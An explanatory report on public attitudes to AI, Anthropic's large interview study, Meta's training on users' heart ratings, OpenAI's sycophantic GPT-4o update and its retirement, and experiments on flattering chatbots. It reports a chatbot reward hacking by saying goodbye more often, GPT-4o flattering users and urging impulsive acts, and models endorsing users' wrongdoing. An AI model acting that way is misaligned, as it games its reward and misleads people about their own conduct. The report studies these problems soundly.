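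Opposition to AI may not fade as more people try it. Anthropic found that the heaviest users were disproportionately young, male and college-educated, and many already liked to try new technology early. Their confidence in AI may have led them to use it, rather than resulted from using it. According to Pew Research Center, adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet 48% of those under 30 expect AI to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

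Wider use has not made Americans as a whole more favourable to AI either. Pew found that the share who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although a change in the question may explain part of the rise. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes worsened in 2026 after two years of improvement. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults in Gallup's latest survey thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year before.

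### What a stable majority is worth

The weaknesses of polls don't justify ignoring them. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. If four in ten respondents had no opinion and picked one of the three answers at random, they would add about 13 points to each answer. The other 55 points would have to come from the remaining 60% of respondents, so about 91% of people with a real opinion would have wanted more regulation. Random answers make a large majority look smaller. People without an opinion could create a false majority only if they leaned the same way, for instance because they had all seen the same alarming news.

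The demand for regulation has also held up over time and across pollsters. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked the same question in April 2025 and March 2026, and the share who said the government wasn't doing enough rose from 69% to 74%. In Navigator's polls, the share who wanted more regulation rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. Annenberg's figure rose from 65% to 68% between spring and summer, which could be due to chance. Even among people who expected AI's impact to be very positive, 43% thought the government had done too little, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026).

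Opinion on a specific project can change much faster. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in the four months between the two Annenberg surveys. It rose by a similar amount among people who answered both surveys, so a change in who responded doesn't explain the increase.

Majorities in both parties support more regulation, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans in Annenberg's summer survey, so the result is harder to dismiss as party loyalty. But partisan views are developing on related questions. Pew found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Donald Trump, a Republican, became president in between, so many people were probably judging the administration as much as the task of regulating AI. In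 the same survey, overall distrust of AI companies stayed at 59% because a rise among Democrats offset a fall among Republicans.

These polls are strong evidence against the claim that the public wants AI to develop faster, since only 8% in AP-NORC's poll and 2% in Pew's thought it was moving too slowly. They are less useful to an official who has to write the rules. When Annenberg asked in spring 2026 whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% weren't sure. But only 1% had been unsure whether the government had done enough.

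## What do people report from their own experience of AI?

Multiple-choice polls can only record the answers that pollsters thought to offer. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to answer an AI interviewer's open questions about what they wanted from AI and what they feared. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Many of them described a benefit and a harm that came from the same use of AI, which suggests that goals can conflict within one person as well as between groups.

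### Claude as interviewer

The interviewer was a version of Claude with instructions for conducting interviews. It asked everyone the same main questions and wrote its own follow-ups. One participant published their conversation as *anthropic research subject #80,508*. In it, the interviewer first asked what the participant had last used a chatbot for, then what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, and then whether AI had ever taken a step towards that. It then asked how AI might develop in ways that went against their values.

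Claude also sorted the answers, putting each person's main hope into one category but allowing several for their fears. The most common hope was to do better work (19%), followed by personal growth or wellbeing and help with organising life (14% each). When the interviewer asked why people wanted to be more productive, some gave reasons outside work. An office worker in Colombia, for example, had been able to cook with their mother on a Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

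The most common fears were that AI is unreliable (27%), that it will harm jobs and the economy (22%), and that people will lose control over their own decisions (22%). These percentages count only fears people raised themselves, so they are not comparable with results from a poll that lists each fear. The figure for privacy and surveillance was 13%, far below that in the Swiss survey, which asked about privacy directly.

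### Five benefits and the harms that go with them

Anthropic also had Claude search each full interview for five benefits, each paired with a competing harm, and record whether the person spoke about each one from experience or expectation. Experience included things people had seen happen to others, but not things they had read in the news.

| Benefit | Experienced / expected | Harm | Experienced / expected |
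|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, 33% | 30% / 3% | Loss of thinking skills, 17% | 8% / 9% |
| Better decisions, 22% | 19% / 3% | Unreliable answers, 37% | 29% / 8% |
| Emotional support, 16% | 13% / 3% | Emotional dependence, 12% | 5% / 7% |
| Saving time, 50% | 37% / 13% | Losing time or getting busier, 18% | 17% / 1% |
| Economic opportunity, 28% | 19% / 9% | Losing work or income, 18% | 4% / 14% |

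Unless otherwise stated, the figures are shares of everyone interviewed. Among people who mentioned learning, 91% spoke from experience, compared with 46% of those who mentioned a loss of thinking skills. In four of the five pairs, people who mentioned the benefit were more likely to speak from experience than those who mentioned the harm. Time was the exception. Nearly everyone who complained of losing time had experienced it, perhaps because people notice straight away when they spend an hour checking AI's work. A gradual loss of skill is much harder to notice in oneself, so the 8% who had seen it may be an underestimate.

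Teachers may be better placed than students to notice a loss of thinking skills. About 24% of teachers had witnessed it, presumably in their students, while 16% of students reported signs of it. Among people in skilled trades, 45% had experienced learning benefits and only 4% had seen any loss of skill. Anthropic suggests that AI helps most when people have chosen to learn, and that students with an assignment to hand in are more tempted to use AI as a shortcut.

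Unreliability was the only harm mentioned by more people than its matching benefit. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced it firsthand, but lawyers also reported the highest rate of better decisions. They may have used AI for harder questions than most people did, and both good advice and mistakes matter more on such questions.

### Wanting support and fearing dependence

AI's constant availability helped one respondent and harmed another. The first, in Argentina, described talking to AI at three in the morning while waiting for medication to work, when their wife was asleep and their psychologist was unavailable. The second, in South Korea, turned to Claude when a friendship became strained, but lost the friend and regretted not talking to them instead.

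Anthropic found that people who valued emotional support were three times as likely as respondents in general to fear becoming dependent on it. The published figures make it possible to see how many people this involves. Support came up in 16% of interviews, dependence in 12%, and at least one of the two in 22%, so the share who raised both is:

16% + 12% − 22% = 6%, or nearly 5,000 people.

Of all respondents, 16% valued support, 12% feared dependence, and 6% raised both. If the two answers were unrelated, only about 2% would have raised both. More than a third of those who valued support also feared dependence, compared with 12% of all respondents.

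This is good evidence that many people feel both sides of the conflict, but weaker evidence for Anthropic's broader conclusion that people don't divide into optimists and pessimists. Most of those who valued emotional support didn't mention dependence, and about half of those who mentioned dependence didn't describe support as a benefit.

Economic hopes and fears seem to be split between groups more than combined in the same person. The correlation between them was 0.16, compared with an average of 0.25 for all five pairs of hopes and fears. About 47% of independent workers, such as entrepreneurs and small business owners, reported real economic gains, compared with 14% of employees at institutions, while worry about losing work was similar across jobs. Freelance artists and writers came closest to experiencing both, with 23% reporting gains and 17% reporting that their work had become less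 secure.

People with mixed feelings are easy to miscount. If a company asked users to vote for or against more emotional support from its chatbot, someone who wanted help at night but feared relying on it could express only one of those feelings. The company wouldn't learn from the vote that they might prefer a chatbot that listens but also encourages them to call a friend.

Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?*, a commentary on the study and its appendix, reports that benefits and harms were more closely correlated in people's experiences of AI (0.20 on average) than in their expectations (0.07). The commentary concludes that people discover the harms of AI by using it. That is plausible, but a single interview can't show which came first, and someone who has used AI a lot will have more benefits and harms to describe.

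### Too restricted and too agreeable

In the same interviews, 11.7% complained that AI was too restricted, for instance because it blocked legitimate requests, and 10.8% complained that it was too agreeable. One person in the second group said Claude had reinforced a distorted view of problems in their family and should have been more critical.

A developer could conclude that both complaints are common, since each came unprompted from roughly 9,000 people. Loosening or tightening every rule at once would probably disappoint many of them. The complaints are not exact opposites, so the developer could also look for changes that address both. A chatbot is too restricted if it refuses to explain how to appeal against a benefit decision, and too agreeable if it assures an ineligible claimant that they will win. A better chatbot would explain how to appeal and say that the claim is weak.

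The developer could not conclude from the near match between the two percentages that the present balance is right. The percentages count people but don't measure severity, and a blocked request may waste five minutes while a reinforced delusion may damage a family. They also don't show which goal should give way when the two conflict, as when a distressed user wants agreement and would experience any challenge as paternalism. The interviewer had also asked about AI in general and how it might develop, so the percentages aren't complaint rates for Claude.

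### How much the method may have influenced the answers

The interviews included only active Claude users, who had found it useful enough to keep using. Claude rated 67% of them as positive about AI overall. The American polls found much more pessimism, especially among people who rarely use AI. The interviews can show that some experiences occur, and which ones occur together among users, but the percentages don't describe the public.

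Anthropic had an interest in the results, and its own product asked the questions, sorted the answers and picked out representative quotations, which staff then reviewed. The published transcript suggests how this could have affected the results. The interviewer introduced itself as coming from Anthropic and repeatedly praised the participant, calling one answer "beautifully articulated". Praise may encourage people to say more, but it also rewards what they have just said. The interviewer also asked participants not to share health details, which may have discouraged some from describing the emotional effects of AI.

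This participant did describe one, but only when the interviewer asked at the end if there was anything else. A chatbot had once encouraged them to dwell on their worries during a stressful period, and they spent several days in a bad state. Anthropic took its list of fears from answers to the earlier question about how AI might develop, so this episode could easily have been left out. The search for the five pairs covered the whole interview. This difference probably helps explain why unreliability was 27% in the list of fears and 37% in the pairs.

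AI interviewing has had little independent testing. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a trained person or an AI system. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew out about 65% more text. Two coders found no detectable difference in how specific the answers were, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference of up to three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. The researchers also discarded the AI's four interviews from the first day, when it repeated questions and in one case wrote long passages about something else. They used a small model, so a newer one might well do better. The students were discussing how they sought help with their studies, so the experiment doesn't show whether people are frank about an AI product when that product interviews them.

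A reader of Hybrid Horizons who had run large surveys inside other products doubted that the conversational format added much, writing that simple open questions had also drawn intensely personal answers. Anthropic could easily have tested this by giving a comparison group a plain form with the same four questions, but it didn't.

The order of the questions may also be a problem. People who have just described a hope may think of the fear most closely related to it, which would make the two seem more connected than they are. Anthropic acknowledges this and offers two replies. The first is that question order should have affected all five pairs about equally, but people who mentioned a benefit were between 1.6 and 3.0 times as likely as respondents in general to mention the matching harm, depending on the pair. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the ratio depends partly on how common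 the answers are. Half of all respondents mentioned saving time, so the ratio for that pair could not have exceeded 2, even if everyone who mentioned losing time had also mentioned saving it.

The second reply is more convincing. People who hoped for emotional support worried more about becoming dependent on it than about being denied it, even though a question about what might go against their vision would, if anything, have led them to mention obstacles. Some evidence from outside Anthropic also supports this reply. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that very heavy use of ChatGPT was associated with more self-reported signs of dependence, both in usage data and in a randomised trial.

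Self-reports have limits, whoever collects them. When Anthropic (2025) first tried its interviewer on 1,250 professionals, 65% said AI mainly worked with them on tasks and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. Records of Claude conversations showed an almost even split, 47% to 49%. The two groups of people were different, and users may edit Claude's work after the conversation ends, but some professionals may also have overestimated their own part. People can also misjudge harm. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that, in an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations, users at first gave positive ratings to conversations in which Claude had undermined their decision-making.

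Outside researchers could check the usage records more easily than they could check the company's account of them. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with three outside research groups, at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project runs regular online consultations called Global Dialogues, each with about 1,000 people from some 70 countries. Participants answer set questions and explain their views in their own words. The project is outside Anthropic, but its *Democracy and AI* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the project's partners.

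Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which covers seven rounds from 2025, reports that 67% of people used AI for emotional support at least once a month. This can't be true of the whole world, and the sample probably contains a far higher share of AI users than the general population. The gap between 67% and the 16% in Anthropic's interviews also reflects the different questions. A person who asks a chatbot for comfort once a month can truthfully say so when asked, but not mention it when describing what they want from AI. According to Hybrid Horizons, an earlier Anthropic analysis classed only 2.9% of Claude conversations as emotional, so a company that looked only at its traffic might think emotional support hardly mattered to its users.

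Participants often wanted things that are hard to achieve together. In the same report, 80.7% saw AI as a valuable educational tool for children, and 87.4% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 68% held both views. These direct questions give firmer evidence of mixed feelings than Anthropic's interviews, because participants didn't have to bring up both subjects themselves.

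The seventh round covered agreement and correction. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* found that 77.4% wanted AI to offer other viewpoints or corrections when a user discusses something inaccurate, while 37% named "validation and understanding" as a main benefit of using it. If the two figures describe the same group, some people must have given both answers. They may want a chatbot to understand how they feel and still correct their facts. It can do both unless the mistaken fact is the reason for the feeling.

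Participants in the same round also said what a company should do when a conversation suggests that someone is in a mental health crisis. When they imagined a friend in crisis, 30.1% wanted a human to read the conversation and reach out. When they imagined themselves, 38.9% preferred a simple referral to a crisis line, and 12.9% wanted the company to do nothing, to protect their privacy. Both positions are understandable, but a company can't easily follow both, because it has to choose one rule for reading private conversations, and its users are also other people's friends.

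### People who did not choose to use AI

Some people encounter AI only because an employer or public office introduced it. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 70% of British adults surveyed in June 2026 thought avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible.

Social workers in Britain increasingly use AI to transcribe meetings. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, interviewed 39 of them across 17 local authorities, and almost all described benefits, according to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*. In *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), the institute's Imogen Parker argues that the tools could give social workers much more time with people in their care, but that errors could have serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly. Claude users who save time but find mistakes can weigh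 one against the other. In social work, the employee saves the time, but a false statement may end up in the file of someone who never used the tool. The local authorities' evaluations concentrated on efficiency and paid less attention to people receiving care. The institute's interviews were with staff too, and it recommended an advisory board of people with experience of care (Local Government Lawyer, *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*).

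Amnesty International collected testimony from people claiming benefits in Britain. Its UK branch reports that the benefits department's use of AI left disabled people, people in poverty and those without internet skills in "bureaucratic limbo". One claimant asked for compassion and easier forms. According to JURIST's *UK use of AI in digital welfare system sparks human rights concerns* (2025), this report and an earlier one drew on 782 interviews with claimants and welfare advisers, and people who tried to telephone instead often faced long waits and got little help.

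Amnesty campaigns for changes to the benefits system, and its testimony can't show how common these experiences are. Some of the complaints may be about online forms or low payments, which would remain even if the department stopped using AI. But a customer survey would miss many of these people. Amnesty International (2025) wants claimants to be able to find out how AI made a decision about them and ask for a different decision, though neither would be much use to someone who can't get through on the phone.

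Another Ada Lovelace Institute project worked with 47 people in Belfast, Southampton and Brixton, in south London, many from groups that AI research tends to overlook. Most of the technologies they discussed weren't yet in use where they lived, so they mainly described expectations, unlike Amnesty's claimants, who described experiences. *Making good* (O'Keeffe, Kambo and colleagues, 2025) found that participants accepted AI's importance to the economy but saw growth as only one part of the public good, alongside fairness, social connection and reliable services. They wanted AI to benefit everyone while protecting the most vulnerable, and they wanted communities to have more control over how it entered their lives. They also said organisations should use AI only where it was necessary and effective. Like the unanimous recommendation in Snohomish County, this leaves open who decides when AI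 is necessary, and a department short of staff may decide differently from the people waiting for its help.

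## What happens when companies steer by user feedback?

Anthropic asked Claude users to explain what they wanted from AI. A thumbs-up includes no explanation, but it can affect a model more directly, because companies use ratings to train the next version. One person's rating of one answer then helps shape how the model answers everyone else.

### From a heart to a new model

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta describe the whole process of using ratings to change a model. They worked with the heart emoji that people can attach to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in 1,000 receives a heart, but the researchers preferred hearts to thumbs-up because hearts on a person's first day better predicted whether that person would still be using the chatbot in the second week.

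They next built a reward model, a separate AI model that predicts how likely the latest answer in a conversation is to receive a heart. It learned from a million examples, a tenth of which had hearts. The chatbot then wrote four answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made the chatbot more likely to produce answers like the highest-scoring one.

The last step before a release decision is an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions and compares how they react. In Meta's test, each version answered at least a million prompts. The researchers also checked the reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users had given, so a company could use it to stop an unpopular version before any user saw it.

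Recommendation systems on YouTube and Facebook have long learned from what people click and watch. Two earlier chatbot projects, JUICER (2022) and BlenderBot 3x (2023), learned from users' ratings and written criticism. But chatbot developers have mostly relied on paid annotators, who compare answers under written guidelines. Han and colleagues argue that these annotators' judgements may not match what everyday users care about.

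### Several goals in one sum

Meta trained with one reward model for hearts, another for helpfulness, which learned from annotators' comparisons, and a third for safety. Each had a weight that set how strongly it influenced the training. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

A simplified example shows what such weights do. Suppose someone with a weak claim asks the county's benefits chatbot whether to appeal. One possible answer explains that the case is weak, and another promises that the claimant will win. With invented scores between 0 and 1, and Meta's weights, the totals are:

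| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Hearts | Total if hearts weigh 0.1 | Total if hearts weigh 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your case is weak" | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| "You will win" | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The honest answer narrowly wins with the lower weight and clearly loses with the higher one. At a weight of 0.3, an extra point for hearts makes up for a loss of 0.43 points of helpfulness (0.3 ÷ 0.7), and at 0.1 it makes up for only 0.14. The company therefore ranks its goals against each other through a training setting that the users who click on hearts never see and have no say in.

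The table adds up three scores for every answer, but Han and colleagues gave each reward model its own set of prompts. The same chatbot still learned from all three models, and giving more weight to hearts made it worse at the other goals.

| Weight for hearts | Hearts received in the live test | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
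| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain was small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million prompts to about 1,280. According to the paper's introduction, the gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score and a drop in safety scores. The researchers thought the version with a weight of 0.1 struck the better balance.

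The rise in goodbyes is an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to encourage. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, and in some conversations the version with the highest weight said it repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

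A more serious flaw of the hearts was that people seldom reward a chatbot for refusing a request, so the reward model sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the safety model to counteract this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT since May 2024. The company withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too eager to please. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what changed in the training and why the usual checks did not stop the launch.

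The update combined several changes, including newer data, a change to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

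A signal can lose influence in this way even if nobody lowers its weight. Meta kept the weight for helpfulness at 0.7, but its share of the total weight fell from 70% to 54% (0.7 ÷ 1.3) when Meta gave hearts a weight of 0.3. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the weights it used for each signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings and how much from the other changes.

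Before releasing an update to a model, OpenAI ran it through fixed sets of test questions and safety checks, had experienced staff talk to it, and tried it on a small number of users. The model did well on the test questions, and the users seemed to like it, but some of the staff said it "felt" slightly off. None of the checks measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models, already discouraged it. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

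OpenAI said that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, describes a clearer warning. According to employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that the new version validated users with over-the-top language and set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Users in the trial were also more likely to return to this version daily. Both accounts could be true if the team's discussion never became a formal objection, but the newspaper's version makes the launch harder to excuse.

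Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, is more sympathetic. It estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and says it feels risky to rely on a tester's impression when the other scores look fine. Odd models are common during development, and it is often hard to say what is wrong with them.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

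The company also promised to treat faults such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback, and said it would announce even small updates.

Under a blocking rule, a model that flatters too much fails however popular it is, whereas if the goals were summed, enough approval from users could make up for any amount of flattery. Han and colleagues propose a similar rule for hearts, which would count only if an answer had already scored well on helpfulness. Somebody still has to decide how much flattery is too much, and in April 2025 a vague sense that the tone was off might not have been enough to block the model.

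### The withdrawal and retirement of GPT-4o

Three months later, OpenAI had the opposite problem. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted at the time that the old models disappeared as soon as an account received the new one. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back. He admitted that the company had "underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, and promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

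Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, for example as a friend, and 13% described depending on it for work. Some users objected mainly to losing the choice, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what the protesters cared about but are weak evidence of how many users agreed.

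The protesters could select GPT-4o again, but they did not always get its responses. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) lists this among the changes that prolonged the dispute. For people who valued GPT-4o as a confidant, the switch affected the conversations they cared about most.

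On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026) that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that the protesters' feedback had shaped newer models, which now offered a friendlier style and controls for warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The two weeks' notice was longer than in August but still short. Business customers could keep the model in their customised chatbots for seven more weeks.

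The 0.1% figure understates how much people wanted the model. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved* notes that it could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Only customers paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so they counted toward the total but could not choose the model. Small (2026), in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it.

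There is good reason to think dependence mattered, though OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention it. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among the improvements over GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says OpenAI officials found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain. By then the company faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model's affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). Munmun De Choudhury, a professor who advises OpenAI on well-being, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "kept a lot of people glued to it".

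People who worry about dependence can read the protests as further evidence of it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of several generations of GPT models, relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. On this view, the attachment is a safety problem. The concern is reasonable, but taken alone it would let a company dismiss any protest, because stronger objections would be treated as proof of greater dependence. It also doesn't explain the complaints of people who had built their work around GPT-4o and had a practical reason to object.

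Wu studied 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that in many of them, people wrote about more than the loss of one companion. They questioned whether the newer models were adequate replacements and whether OpenAI had made its decisions reasonably. Wu concludes that a newer version does not necessarily replace an older one for users, and that companies should consider users' experience before retiring a model. The study covers only posts with the campaign's hashtag, so it leaves out users who were glad to see GPT-4o go or never noticed.

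To tell whether the attached users were better off with or without the model, a company would need evidence about what happens to people over time. The protests and usage figures could not provide it.

### Do people prefer flattering answers?

Experiments suggest that most people do, at least when they ask for personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the writer in all of the chosen posts, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

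The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI model, which either endorsed their behaviour or did not. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute and read an answer from a chatbot. People trusted an answer less when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much.

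Across the three experiments, people rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher for quality and were about 13% more willing to return for similar advice. A company that trained on these ratings would push its model towards flattery. Many participants described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair", so they weren't knowingly choosing comfort over good advice.

A weakness of this design is that the other model disapproved of what people had done, so some of the difference could come from their reaction to being criticized. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by adding a neutral model, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. It also followed people for longer. The largest of its five studies had 1,364 American participants in four groups. Three groups discussed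 personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging model in 12 sessions over three weeks, and the fourth did not use AI for the study.

By the end, users of the flattering model felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts than users of the neutral model (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, and the study found no difference in emotional well-being. The effects are small, and the researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects could still matter across hundreds of millions of users. That depends on whether the effects grow or fade after three weeks, which is not yet known.

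In another of the five studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three models, without being told which was which, and then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The flattering model was picked by 54.6%. Those who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

This result casts doubt on letting users choose the model's style, one of the remedies OpenAI offered after both episodes. If most people pick flattery when they have a choice, a menu of personalities won't protect them from it. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that developers need to change the models themselves. But 45.4% preferred one of the other two models, and a menu would serve those people better than a flattering default.

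### Whose approval the ratings measure

Heavy users supply most of the ratings. At Meta's average of one heart per 1,000 messages, someone who sends 100 messages a day would leave a heart every ten days, and someone who sends five would leave one about every 200 days, so the heavier user has 20 times the influence. Hearts are also most common in certain kinds of conversation, including those where people bond with the chatbot. People who want a companion can therefore change the chatbot's tone for people who only want help with a form.

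The bias can also grow over time, because people who leave stop giving ratings. If a company trains on what the remaining users like, the next version may suit them even better and drive away more of the others.

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the other person in the dispute was less likely to get an apology and could not rate the conversation. It would still have counted as a success if the user gave it a thumbs-up.

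After the April episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether people stay with a product, are much harder to predict from a single answer. Whether people stay is also a poor measure of their welfare. Users came back more often to the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw, and OpenAI's study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked long daily use to worse outcomes.

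Despite these biases, a company that ignored its users would make other mistakes. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that the industry has mostly judged new models by their scores on standard tests and paid little attention to the work or companionship that new models disrupt. OpenAI had plenty of test results for GPT-5 but did not foresee how users would react to losing GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, users' comments led to improvements in the tone and relevance of a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, that are hard to capture in tests. A thumbs-down also points to a particular answer that went wrong, which a poll or an assembly can rarely do.

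User feedback also arrives faster than a citizens' assembly can meet. Users' ratings helped cause the sycophancy of OpenAI's model in April 2025, but users' reactions helped the company recognise it within two days of the full release.

A company or public body could correct some of the bias towards immediate approval by asking the same people again later. The county, for instance, could ask claimants to rate its chatbot at the end of the conversation and again after a decision on their claim. Someone whom the chatbot had wrongly told to expect a payment might rate it highly at first but poorly after the decision. Fewer people would answer the second request, and their answers would arrive months later, so the county would still have to decide how much weight to give each rating.

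## How have AI companies used public input to write rules for model behaviour?

User ratings can change a model's behaviour without anyone writing a rule, but companies also write rules, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public what those rules should be. Both companies published the votes or rankings they collected, which makes it easier to distinguish the public's influence from the staff's judgement.

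### The public constitution of 2023

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles. In its 2023 method, Constitutional AI, a model compares possible answers by a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and training favours the answers that fit it better. Anthropic's staff had chosen the principles, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tested what would happen if the public chose the principles instead.

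*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,002 American adults, matched to the population on age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. About four in ten Americans had not heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

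Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and each person had to vote on 30 before writing any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

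Some of these removals were substantive. For example, the researchers dropped the idea that AI should report illegal activity, because changing a chatbot's constitution would not give it any means of reporting. That was true of chatbots in 2023, but a company could not give the same reason today for an AI agent that sends emails.

### How Polis scores agreement

Polis groups participants by how they vote, so people who agree and disagree with the same statements end up together, whatever their age or party. In this experiment it found two groups. It then gives each statement a score called group-aware consensus, which for two groups is:

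score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

If there are more groups, Polis multiplies by the share in each of them. Suppose the county asks 1,000 residents about its benefits chatbot, and Polis puts 800 of them in group A and 200 in group B. With invented votes, the scores might be:

| Statement | A agrees | B agrees | All agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot should say when it isn't sure | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
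| The chatbot should read claimants' files | 97% | 42% | 86% | 0.41 |
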